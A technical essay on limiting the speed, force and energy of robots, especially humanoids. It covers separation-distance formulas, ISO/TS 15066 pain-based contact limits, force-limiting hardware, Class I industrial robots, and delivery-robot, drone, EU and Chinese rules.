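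*v* = √(*w*² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT* − *w*

With the numbers above, the robot can move at up to 1.3 m/s when a person is 1.5 m away, and must stand still when the person is 0.46 m away. A robot in a busy aisle would spend much of its day slowing down. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that most safety improvements have reduced efficiency, which makes companies less willing to let people and robots work together.

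All of this depends on the sensors detecting the person. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. At level d, which the 2025 standard requires for all but the smallest, slowest and weakest industrial robots, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. Hoffmann asks whether the depth camera and person-recognition software in his case could meet any of these levels, and says that working 99.9% of the time is not good enough. Over an eight-hour shift, the remaining 0.1% adds up to about 29 seconds in which the robot may fail to detect someone.

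A walking robot may also need a step or two to stop. If a humanoid moving at 2.24 m/s reacts in 0.1 s and takes another second to halt, the formula gives 3.4 m. Few homes have that much clear floor. The method also requires a working safety system, so it reduces collisions but does not give people a way to stop a robot whose controls have failed or been hacked.

### The 250 mm/s limit and ISO 13855

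Sometimes a worker has to stand next to an industrial arm while it moves, usually to teach it a new path with a handheld control. For this work, ISO 10218 has a manual reduced-speed mode that limits the tool to 250 mm/s. The worker also holds a switch that stops the arm when they let go or squeeze too hard. If they need a second to notice that something is wrong, the tool travels 25 cm in that time, compared with 2 m at a working speed of 2 m/s.

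Nearly everyone could outrun a robot limited to 250 mm/s (0.25 m/s). A 90-year-old woman walking at the median speed for her age is twice as fast, though the slowest 5% of her age group, at 0.18 m/s or less, are slower than the robot. A humanoid moving at 250 mm/s would take 20 seconds to cross a 5 m room.

Hartmann and colleagues list the same 250 mm/s limit for a new category of robot, Class I. These robots also have a moving mass of at most 10 kg and exert at most 50 N. Their safety functions need only meet level b, which allows a higher probability of dangerous failure, because the robots can do less damage when those functions fail. But the standard excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that deal with the public, so it does not apply to a household humanoid.

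The 1.6 m/s walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place a light curtain, scanner or similar device. Its basic rule is

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowances

The total stopping time runs from the moment the device detects someone until the machine is still. For a hand that reaches in from close by, the approach speed is 2 m/s. The 2024 edition, which replaced the 2010 edition, splits the allowance into the distance a person can reach past the device before it responds and a supplement for factors such as measurement error. In the 2010 edition, the reach allowance for a person leaning through a set of light beams was 0.85 m, about an arm's length, so the 0.3 m in the worked example would be far too little for such a device.

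People can also move faster than the assumed walking speed. A quarter of the Singapore adults walked faster than 1.7 m/s when asked to hurry, and the standard leaves out running, jumping and falling. Factories can forbid running, but a family can hardly stop a child from doing it. If a child runs at 3 m/s towards the robot in the 1 m/s example, the required separation rises from 1.2 m to about 1.75 m.

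### Speed caps in hardware and software

A designer can build a speed cap into the motors and gears or enforce it with software. Software can override the hardware cap only through the field weakening described earlier. Raising it any other way requires opening the robot and changing parts.

The difficulty is to put the cap in the right place. A simple electric motor loses torque steadily as it speeds up:

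torque = maximum torque × (1 − speed / no-load speed)

A motor turns fastest at its no-load speed, where it has no torque left to do any work. If a wheeled robot needs half of its motors' maximum torque to climb a ramp at 5 mph, its no-load speed must be at least 10 mph, and it could get close to that on level ground. A speed cap set for a full battery also drops by almost 30% as the charge runs down, because a lithium cell supplies about 4.2 V when full and about 3 V when nearly empty.

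A higher gear ratio also makes the joint stronger and harder to push from outside. Quadrupling the ratio makes the motor's rotor resist a person pushing against the limb 16 times as strongly. A motor winding designed for a lower speed avoids these effects, but the robot is still slower at every task, including those it does in an empty room.

The size of a robot's wheels and how fast they turn determine its top speed. A legged robot's walking speed depends on step length as well as joint speed, and the speed of a hand combines the movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Slow joints therefore keep a humanoid slow, but they do not set an exact speed limit for its body or hands.

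Software can set an exact speed limit and change it from moment to moment, for instance to 0.25 m/s beside a person and 2 m/s when the room is empty. A limit set only in the walking program can fail when that program fails, so a safety-rated monitor is separate from it. The monitor typically compares two speed measurements and stops the robot if they disagree or exceed the limit, so a single broken sensor should not defeat it. It requires extra electronics, testing and certification, and it causes some unnecessary stops if the limit is close to the normal working speed.

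Someone can still deliberately change such a monitor. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for checks such as checksums, which are short codes that reveal when someone has altered a safety setting, and requires manufacturers to assess the cyber threats to their robots. These measures make tampering harder, but a manufacturer that wants a faster product can still raise the speed limit with its own update. It therefore makes sense to combine gears and motors that cannot go far beyond the fastest speed the job needs with a monitor that holds the robot to a lower speed around people.

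### Why a balancing robot may need to move fast

A speed cap on a two-legged robot can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. If someone shoves the robot hard enough, it has to catch itself with a quick step, as a person would, and a cap that prevents that step can make it fall. Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that a falling humanoid of 60 kg or more can trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath.

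A simple model shows how quick. Treat the robot as a mass balanced on a thin leg, with its centre of mass at height *h*. As it tips, the spot where the other foot must land to bring it to rest moves away:

distance to the landing spot = *v* × τ × e^(*t*/τ), where τ = √(*h*/*g*)

Here *v* is the speed the shove gives the body, *t* is the time since the shove and e is about 2.72. For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, τ is 0.3 s. A foot moving at a constant speed *c* covers a distance of *c* × *t* by time *t*. The speed it needs to reach the landing spot is lowest at *t* = τ, so *c* must be at least e × *v*, or about 2.7 times the speed the shove gives the body.

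In the model, a robot whose foot speed is capped at 2.24 m/s can stay upright after a shove that sets it moving at up to 0.82 m/s. For a 57 kg robot, this is a push of about 235 N lasting a fifth of a second. If the cap is 1 m/s, a push of about 105 N for the same time is enough to knock the robot down. Real robots do better than the model because they have wide feet, can swing their arms and can take several steps, but they also need fast legs to recover from a hard push.

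The most dangerous way to enforce the cap is to cut the motors' power as soon as a foot exceeds the limit, because a robot taking a quick step to recover from a stumble would then fall. Designers can instead cap the robot's planned walking speed and allow short bursts for recovery. But a foot moving that quickly can kick someone standing nearby, and the program could trigger a burst by wrongly detecting a stumble. The separation formula therefore has to use the speed of the recovery step, even if the robot otherwise walks slowly.

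## Strength: limiting the force of contact

A robot that works within arm's reach of people will sometimes touch them, so keeping a distance is not enough. Power and force limiting, another method in the industrial standards, allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

The standards treat bumps and squeezes differently. In a bump (transient contact), the body part can move away, and the force depends mainly on the mass and speed of the robot's limb. In a squeeze (quasi-static contact), the robot traps the body part against something solid, and the force lasts as long as the motors keep pushing. Weak motors limit the force of a squeeze but hardly soften a bump from a heavy arm already moving. Making the arm lighter softens the bump, but the arm can still crush a hand if its motors are strong.

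### Limits based on pain

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that also contains the separation formula. Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for complete robot installations, adopts them unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The new edition applies the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer to a robot alone. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots illustrated the reason in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* by asking whether a "wimpy" robot would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife. The European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial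 robots*, so following it now counts as evidence of compliance with EU machinery law.

The limits mark the point where pressure begins to hurt, which is well below the point of injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this point at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They pressed slowly with a flat metal stamp of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges, according to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) in *New standards for industrial robots*. ISO/TS 15066 doubles the permitted force for bumps lasting less than half a second, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The limit stays the same for the skull, forehead and face.

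The evidence for the doubling is thin. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, searched the literature and found only a few experiments in which volunteers were struck lightly enough to suffer a bruise at most. DGUV (2019), the German Social Accident Insurance, describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional. Fraunhofer has since used a pendulum and a pressure gauge on more than 100 people to work out new limits for bumps and squeezes at all 29 places. It reported to DGUV that experiments with human subjects had never verified the old limits. That seems too sweeping, given the Mainz measurements, but it is a fair criticism of the doubled values. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, so the limits may be too high for a child or a frail old person.

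### From permitted force to permitted speed

A programmer can control a robot's speed more easily than the force of an accidental collision, so ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits into speed limits. It models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot's effective mass *m*R, at the point and in the direction of the collision, and the effective mass *m*H of the body part it hits. The spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the soft tissue.

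Suppose the robot moves at speed *v* and the person stands still. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is *v* × *m*R/(*m*R + *m*H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at this moment from the robot's original kinetic energy gives the energy stored in the tissue:

stored energy = ½ × μ × *v*², where μ = *m*R × *m*H/(*m*R + *m*H)

The combined mass μ is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring pressed with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

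permitted speed = *F*/√(*k* × μ)

Zanella and colleagues point out that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so whether the robot bounces off afterwards does not affect the limit.

For a bump to the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum force of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a body mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the combined mass is 10 × 40/50 = 8 kg, and the permitted speed is 280/√(25,000 × 8) ≈ 0.63 m/s. With an effective mass of 30 kg, the combined mass is 17.1 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.43 m/s. In both cases the tissue stores about 1.6 J and compresses by 11 mm.

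The table lists the specification's values for several body parts and the speeds they allow for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg. In the squeeze case, the body part cannot move, so the combined mass is the robot's 10 kg.

| Body part | Force limit, squeeze | Force limit, bump | Stiffness | Body mass | Permitted speed, bump | Permitted speed, squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.19 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
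| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.66 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

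Zanella and colleagues calculate speeds for a lighter arm, the Franka Emika Panda, which has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. For that mass, the formula above gives 0.80 m/s for a bump to the chest and 1.39 m/s for one to the hand, while their figures work out to about 0.88 and 1.99 m/s. The two sets of speeds differ by less than 10% for the other body parts in the table.

The specification gives the thigh a mass of 75 kg, counting the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot swing out of the way. The robot may hit a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s because the hand weighs little and gives way at once. If the hand is lying on a table, the permitted speed drops to about an eighth of that.

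Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for keeping the formula in which the body part can recoil, even though it lowers the force limit for a squeeze. For the trapped hand, this would allow 0.68 m/s, four times the speed in the table. They recommend treating the body part as immovable wherever the robot could trap it.

The force limits also assume that the robot touches the skin over about 1 cm². A sharper edge concentrates the force, so the permitted speed falls in proportion to the contact area, while a broad, rounded surface allows a higher speed.

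### How well the model predicts a collision

The robot's effective mass is hard to estimate. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, whatever the arm's pose. But an arm struck at the hand resists much more when it is stretched out towards the person than when it swings sideways. Hoffmann presents measurements in which forces differed by 100% between collisions for which the specification predicts the same force.

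Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit severely conservative because half the robot's mass is often an overestimate of its effective mass. Zanella and colleagues agree that the limit is usually conservative, but warn that in some poses the effective mass exceeds the estimate, making the calculated speed unsafe. Companies therefore measure the contact force on the finished installation.

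The limits slow the robot a great deal when it's uncertain which part of a person it might hit. According to Zanella and colleagues, the Panda could move at about 1.5 m/s on average if it could hit only a chest that was free to move and the robot's effective mass were known exactly. If it might trap someone's face, the limit is 0.10 m/s. At that speed, the 1.2 m move that took 1.5 seconds in the earlier example takes 12 seconds.

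Many force-limited robots move slowly even in an empty room because they are programmed as if contact were always possible. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that avoid this by switching from speed and separation monitoring to contact force limits when someone comes close. This restores much of the lost speed but again depends on sensors that reliably detect people.

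### Crash tests with robots

Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied injury instead of pain. In the 2000s, they drove a lightweight robot arm into a dummy's head at up to 2 m/s at the crash-test facility of ADAC, the German automobile club. The Head Injury Criterion stayed below 25, compared with the several hundred allowed in car-safety tests. They also examined industrial robots weighing from 54 kg to more than two tonnes. Even the heaviest stayed below dangerous values on the car industry's measures when it struck an unsupported head at 2 m/s.

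The contact model explains why the heavy robots did so little extra harm. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, the combined mass is close to that of the head alone. Raising the robot's effective mass from 100 kg to 1,000 kg increases the combined mass from 4.2 to 4.4 kg and the peak force by about 2%. The head moves away from the robot at roughly the robot's speed. The calculation leaves out any second impact, such as the head hitting a wall.

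These results do not justify working at 2 m/s beside a heavy robot. The Head Injury Criterion is based on the head's acceleration and was developed for car crashes, so it doesn't account for cuts or broken facial bones. If the head is against a wall, it can't move away from the impact, and the robot's full mass matters again. Haddadin and colleagues found that being trapped this way could be seriously dangerous, even with a low-mass robot.

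Contact with a robot can hurt at speeds far below those that cause injury. The pain limit for the forehead is 0.19 m/s with a 10 kg robot, about a tenth of the speed in the dummy tests. As Zanella and colleagues note, most injury data come from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor evidence on minor injuries to living people. This makes it hard to judge how far a designer could safely raise a robot's speed above the pain limit. Energy limits have a further weakness, because a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle breaks the skin.

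### Hardware that limits the force

A controller can enforce all these limits in software, for instance by stopping the arm when motor current rises unexpectedly. By then the person has already felt the start of the blow. Several kinds of hardware reduce the force without waiting for the controller, but each makes the robot worse at its work. The examples below use an arm whose hand is 0.6 m from the shoulder joint, and they ignore the arm's own weight.

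Weaker motors limit the force a robot can exert, but they reduce its payload by the same proportion. A joint torque *T* produces a force of *T*/*r* at a distance *r* from the joint. Holding a 10 kg load 0.6 m from the shoulder takes 59 newton metres (N·m) of torque at the shoulder, which is enough for the hand to press with 98 N. Motor torque is also an imperfect limit because the force depends on the arm's position. If the arm folds so that the hand is only 0.3 m from the shoulder, the same torque presses with 196 N. An almost straight elbow works like the lever of a clamp and can push very hard along the arm, even with a weak motor.

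**Low gear ratios.** People can push a joint back by hand if its gearing is low, a property called back-drivability. High gearing magnifies the rotor's inertia. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind 100:1 gears feels like an extra 2.8 kg at the hand. With 10:1 gears it feels like 28 grams. But the motor then has to produce ten times the torque to hold the same load, and the same motor would give off a hundred times the heat in its windings. The designer must accept either a much smaller payload or a larger and heavier motor.

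Back-drivability also lets someone whose hand is caught under the robot's arm lift the arm off, even if the controller has crashed, provided the motor isn't pushing hard. A brake that locks the joint when the power goes out prevents this, so cutting the power can leave the hand trapped.

A series elastic joint has a spring between the gears and the limb. In a collision, the spring twists before the motor rotor's inertia can add to the blow, and the controller can calculate the force from how far the spring has twisted. The spring also makes the joint less precise. A 30 N·m load twists a spring of 300 N·m per radian by 0.1 radian, which lowers the hand by 6 cm. The same load lowers the hand by less than 2 mm in a stiff joint of 10,000 N·m per radian.

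The motor can correct this sag, but the limb still swings on its spring. If the limb's inertia is 1 kg·m², it swings at about 2.8 cycles per second, compared with 16 for the stiff joint. The robot can't accurately make movements much faster than the soft joint's swing, which engineers call a loss of bandwidth. The twisted spring also holds 1.5 J, nearly as much energy as the pain limit allows in a bump to the chest, and releases it if the load slips from the hand. Hoffmann also lists joints with adjustable stiffness, which can be soft during fast movements and stiff during precise ones. The extra parts they need add weight.

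In a **tendon drive**, motors in the base or torso pull the joints with cables, which makes the moving limb lighter and lowers its effective mass. NEO's joints work this way. The cables stretch, though, and with a pulley of 2 cm radius, 1 mm of stretch turns the joint by 0.05 radian, which moves a hand 60 cm away by 3 cm. Sensors at the joint can correct much of this error, but friction and wear in the cables remain, and stretch also limits how quickly the joint can respond.

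**Slipping clutches.** A clutch set to slip at 60 N·m prevents the motor from pushing with more than 100 N at the hand, whatever the software commands. It doesn't remove the momentum of the moving limb, so it limits the force of a squeeze better than the force of a collision. In principle the arm could hold 10 kg still, but it can lift only 6.8 kg when accelerating upwards at half the acceleration of gravity, because the clutch slips under a heavier load. Each slip also shifts the limb relative to the motor, so the robot loses track of the limb's position unless it has a sensor on the limb's side of the clutch.

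Soft padding on a robot acts as a second spring in series with the person's tissue. If the padding is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by 41%, from 0.63 to 0.89 m/s in the first example. The padding must be more than 11 mm thick to absorb that blow without being squashed flat. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports that padding lowered the force of free impacts by about 40%. Padding spreads the pressure of a long squeeze but cannot limit its force, because the motors can still push as hard. It also makes a limb bulkier, traps the motors' heat and makes a gripper less precise.

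These measures work best together because they address different dangers. A light, padded limb softens a collision, and a weak motor or a clutch limits how hard the robot can squeeze. Their drawbacks also add up, since a robot with soft joints, stretching cables and a small motor is both imprecise and weak.

### Class I: an official reward for weakness

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, gives manufacturers a reason to build weak machines. It divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N. An industrial robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II.

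Ferraro and colleagues stress that these limits apply to what the machine could do without any software or safety function. A strong arm limited to 50 N only by its software is therefore still in Class II. If the arm rides on a moving base, the base counts towards the 10 kg limit, which puts most mobile robots in Class II. Even Sprout, the lightest walking robot in the earlier table, weighs more than twice that limit, and it is also outside the standard's scope.

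A Class I robot can use a cheaper safety system because its safety functions need only performance level b instead of d, a level that permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures. A manufacturer can reach level b with a single unmonitored electronic channel, whereas level d usually requires duplicate channels or regular self-tests.

The 50 N limit comes from the Mainz study and is below the onset of pain at every place the researchers measured. The standard tests it over a contact area of 0.5 cm², so the highest pressure is 100 N/cm², also below the pain limits. Ferraro and colleagues complain that the draft they examined did not clearly define the clamping force to be measured and gave the contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another.

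A bump can still exceed 50 N because the moving mass adds to the motor's push. For an arm at the mass and speed limits, with an effective mass of 5 kg and no payload, the contact model gives a force of about 83 N on a chest, which is below the limit of 280 N. The force on a face is about 105 N, which is above the limit of 65 N. A company that uses a Class I robot therefore still has to assess the risk of each application. Ferraro and colleagues add that a dangerous tool may require safety functions above level b, and that the company installing the robot then has to do the extra work.

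Few robots are likely to qualify for Class I, because a force of 50 N can lift only 5 kg, including the gripper, and at the speed limit the arm takes almost five seconds to move something 1.2 m. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

### Strength and usefulness

The squeeze limit for the chest, 140 N, equals the weight of about 14 kg. An arm that can lift more than that can in principle press on someone's chest harder than the limit allows. Lifting a 20 kg box takes about 200 N, and lifting a 70 kg adult takes about 690 N. The motors that lift a load can apply the same force to a person's ribs, so any robot strong enough to lift an adult is also strong enough to hurt one.

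A robot can lift a person without hurting them, because pain depends on pressure as well as force. If the robot spreads the 690 N over 500 cm² of padded forearm, the pressure is only 1.4 N/cm². A fingertip applying the same force would exert several hundred times that pressure. Designers can give the arms broad surfaces and the fingers separate, weaker motors, but a strong arm can still drive a weak hand into someone.

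Raising an adult at 0.1 m/s takes only about 70 watts, and an arm that cannot move faster than this does little harm when it bumps into someone. The speed limit does not reduce how hard the arm can squeeze, though, and a robot this slow would be tiresome to use for anything else.

A manufacturer could also allow full strength only during a lift and enforce a lower limit in software the rest of the time. The people around the robot are then relying on the software again, because it has to recognise correctly when the robot is lifting. A separate machine for heavy lifting, such as a hoist that stays locked until a carer switches it on, avoids this problem but gives up much of the appeal of a general-purpose robot.

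Existing standards offer little guidance for a robot that holds a person. Prather and Keller write in their report for the IEEE Humanoid Study Group that helping an elderly person out of bed is currently beyond the collaborative standard. Zanella and colleagues identify the same gap. The limits apply to collisions, but long or repeated contact can strain muscles and joints even if the force is never excessive.

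### Why the limits do not carry over to humanoids

The Humanoid Study Group concludes that extending today's safety requirements will not be enough for humanoids, because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. The group still proposes building on ISO/TS 15066 for factory and warehouse work. Its objection applies strongly to the contact limits, because the contact model describes one limb touching one body part, and a humanoid can touch people in other ways.

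When a humanoid walks into someone, the mass of its whole body adds to the force of the impact. The study group puts the average humanoid at 66 kg. Under the specification's rule, the effective mass is half of this, so the robot would have to stay below about 0.42 m/s whenever it might bump into someone's chest. That is less than half the usual walking pace of the Singapore adults.

A humanoid can also trap a person without pinning them against a wall, by squeezing them between its arms. The friction under its feet limits how hard it can push someone, but not how hard it can squeeze them. The study group notes that a humanoid's motors may be stronger than those of collaborative robot arms, because they have to carry the robot as well as its load. Most humanoids have hard metal, carbon-fibre or plastic covers, without padding to spread the force.

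Stopping on contact is also harder for a walking robot. A fixed arm can freeze or go slack when it detects a collision, but a walking robot that does either may lose its balance. An average humanoid, 163 cm tall according to the study group, releases about 530 J if it topples from standing. That is more than 300 times the 1.6 J that the pain limit allows in a bump to the chest. Weak motors would not protect a person underneath, because the robot weighs about 650 N, and even half of that resting on someone's chest is more than twice the limit for a squeeze.

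## Weight, speed and energy limits already written into law

Standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary in principle, but lawmakers have set legal limits on weight, speed or impact energy for sidewalk delivery robots and drones, which move among the public. So far, humanoids are covered by general safety duties and a few voluntary numerical limits, and more limits are planned.

### Delivery robots

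A sidewalk delivery robot is a cargo box on wheels that drives itself or takes commands from a remote operator. American states and cities set their own limits for these robots, and the limits vary widely.

Virginia capped delivery robots' speed at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in 2017, according to the Code of Virginia's *Electric personal assistive mobility devices, electric personal delivery devices* (2017). The legislature raised the weight limit from 50 lb (23 kg) to 500 lb (227 kg) in 2020, according to *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020), a bill summary from VPAP, a group that tracks Virginia politics. Pennsylvania legalised even heavier robots the same year. *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, guidance from the state transport department, PennDOT, gives a limit of 550 lb (249 kg) without cargo and top speeds of 12 mph on sidewalks and 25 mph on roads.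 Washington state allowed 120 lb at the time, Pittsburgh City Paper reported.

San Francisco's much stricter 2017 ordinance permits delivery robots on sidewalks only for testing, at no more than 3 mph and with a human operator within 30 feet (9 m), according to The Spoon. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* also lists a citywide limit of nine robots.

The table gives the kinetic energy of an empty robot at each weight and speed. Two rows combine limits from different rules for comparison.

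| Rule | Weight limit | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph | 230 J |
| Virginia's 2020 weight at its 2017 speed | 500 lb (227 kg) | 10 mph | 2,300 J |
| Pennsylvania, sidewalk | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph | 3,600 J |
| Pennsylvania, road | 550 lb (249 kg) | 25 mph | 15,600 J |
| Pennsylvania's weight at San Francisco's speed | 550 lb (249 kg) | 3 mph | 220 J |

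A robot at Pennsylvania's sidewalk limits for weight and speed has about 16 times the kinetic energy that Virginia first allowed, and five times what the 80 kg example humanoid releases by falling over. At 3 mph, the same robot has no more kinetic energy than a 50 lb robot at 10 mph, but it would still be much harder to hold back. With a friction coefficient of 0.6 and strong enough motors, it could push with almost 1,500 N, compared with about 130 N for the 50 lb robot.

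The nearby-operator rule is meant to keep someone close enough to stop the robot, and how well it works depends on the robot's speed. A robot covers 30 feet in about 7 seconds at 3 mph, but in 1.7 seconds at 12 mph. Pennsylvania has the same 30-foot rule for a company's first 180 days and allows remote monitoring afterwards. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Section 8518* (2020) also requires brakes that can stop the robot from 25 mph, but doesn't specify a stopping distance. With the same friction coefficient, the robot would need at least 10.6 m to stop.

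Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx were the main advocates of these laws, according to montco.today's *Pennsylvania Passes One of Least Restrictive Autonomous Delivery Robot Laws* (2020). Pedestrian groups, accessibility groups and labour unions opposed them. Lobbying is therefore a plausible reason for Virginia's tenfold increase, but the article describes the laws as a group and does not show who asked for that change.

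There is no sign that injury data informed any of the figures. PennDOT's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) includes the 550 lb limit in the definition of a delivery robot without giving a reason. *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the fear in San Francisco was that robots would obstruct elderly people, children and people with disabilities. That is a reason to limit the number and size of robots, but it gives little basis for limiting how hard they may hit someone. Limits based on injuries would hardly differ by a factor of eleven between Pennsylvania and Virginia, since people in both states are equally vulnerable to injury.

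### Drones and impact energy

Aviation regulators have thought more carefully about collisions. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 classifies drones by weight and, in one class, by impact energy. In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules has separate categories for flying over people.

| Class | Limit on the drone | Where it may fly |
|---|---|---|
| EU C0 | under 250 g | over bystanders, but not crowds |
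| EU C1 | under 900 g, or less than 80 J passed to a person's head | no planned flight over bystanders |
| EU C2 | under 4 kg | 30 m from bystanders, or 5 m in a 3 m/s low-speed mode |
| US Category 1 | at most 0.55 lb (250 g), no exposed blades that could cut skin | over people |
| US Category 2 | injury no worse than from 11 foot-pounds (15 J), no such blades | over people |
| US Category 3 | injury no worse than from 25 foot-pounds (34 J), no such blades | over people only in passing or at a closed site, never over open-air crowds |

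The American figures limit the severity of injury, not the drone's own kinetic energy. Any injury a Category 2 drone causes must be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds, so a drone that crumples on impact can carry more energy than that. The European limit of 80 J also applies to the energy that reaches the head, measured for a drone that hits at terminal velocity. This is the steady speed a falling object reaches when air resistance balances its weight.

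An energy limit lets the designer trade mass against speed. From the formula for kinetic energy,

permitted speed = √(2 × energy limit / mass)

If all the energy reached the head, a limit of 80 J would allow a 1 kg drone to hit at 12.6 m/s and a 4 kg drone at 6.3 m/s. For a drone that falls out of the sky, air resistance also comes into it. At terminal velocity,

impact energy = *m*² × *g* / (ρ × *A*)

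where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³) and *A* is the drone's drag area, its frontal area multiplied by its drag coefficient. Halving the mass reduces the energy to a quarter, and doubling the drag area halves it. A designer can meet the limit by saving weight, fitting a parachute or making the body soft enough to absorb the blow. A weight limit rewards only the first of these, but anyone with a kitchen scale can check it.

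The EU lets manufacturers qualify a drone for class C1 either by keeping its weight under 900 g or by showing that the energy it would transfer to a person's head stays below a set limit. These tests are not equivalent. A 900 g drone with a drag area of 0.04 m² would reach a falling speed of about 19 m/s and carry 166 J of kinetic energy. Only part of that energy would reach the head, but the manufacturer of a drone just under 900 g does not have to prove how much.

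Energy limits also don't account for cuts, which the American ban on exposed blades covers, or for momentum (mass times speed), which matters for knocking people over. An 80 kg robot moving at 1.4 m/s and a 1 kg drone moving at 12.6 m/s both have about 80 J of kinetic energy, but the robot has about nine times the momentum.

### EU machinery law

The EU has no general cap on the size, weight, speed or strength of machines. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of each machine. A two-tonne industrial arm is legal if the fence and controls around it reduce the risk enough. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a 2023 correction to the text.

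The regulation requires at least one emergency stop on every machine except portable hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any faster. People must be able to see the control clearly and reach it quickly. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

Humanoids will have trouble meeting another condition, that the stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot creates a risk because the robot can fall over. The regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements first, so a controlled crouch could be legal. But it also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, and a walking robot can meet that requirement only while its motors and software work. A draft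 standard for such robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, is meant to provide the details.

The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour or logic that changes through learning. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Both rules suit a learning arm in a factory cell. But the first rule hardly restricts a humanoid that its manufacturer advertises as able to do any household job in any room, because its task and space are so broad.

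Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside testing body has to examine any machine whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A company that uses learned programs for walking and grasping but keeps its stop circuit and speed monitor in conventional electronics may avoid that examination. This gives companies a sensible incentive to keep the safety functions simple, but it also means the learned programs may not require outside testing.

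### Rules and drafts for humanoids

Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Meanwhile, a Chinese official said in October 2026 that the country expected to make more than 100,000 humanoids that year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

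China has published the most specific figures. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and one of them, on motion control, recommends a maximum walking speed of 0.5 m/s near people, as Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports. The newspaper calls this a red line, but the standard is only recommended, according to JRJ's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026), so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

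A humanoid of average weight (66 kg) moving at 0.5 m/s has only about 8 J of kinetic energy, but that speed is still slightly above the 0.42 m/s limit calculated with the contact model for a bump to the chest. The recommendation does not cover falls or swinging arms.

Other figures in the Chinese standards are minimums. A humanoid should be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on level ground, and one that does heavy work should be able to move at least 15 kg. E Lei, who oversees standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, told Beijing Daily that the figures are minimum requirements, not upper limits. The centre also built the record-breaking sprinting robot Tiangong Ultra.

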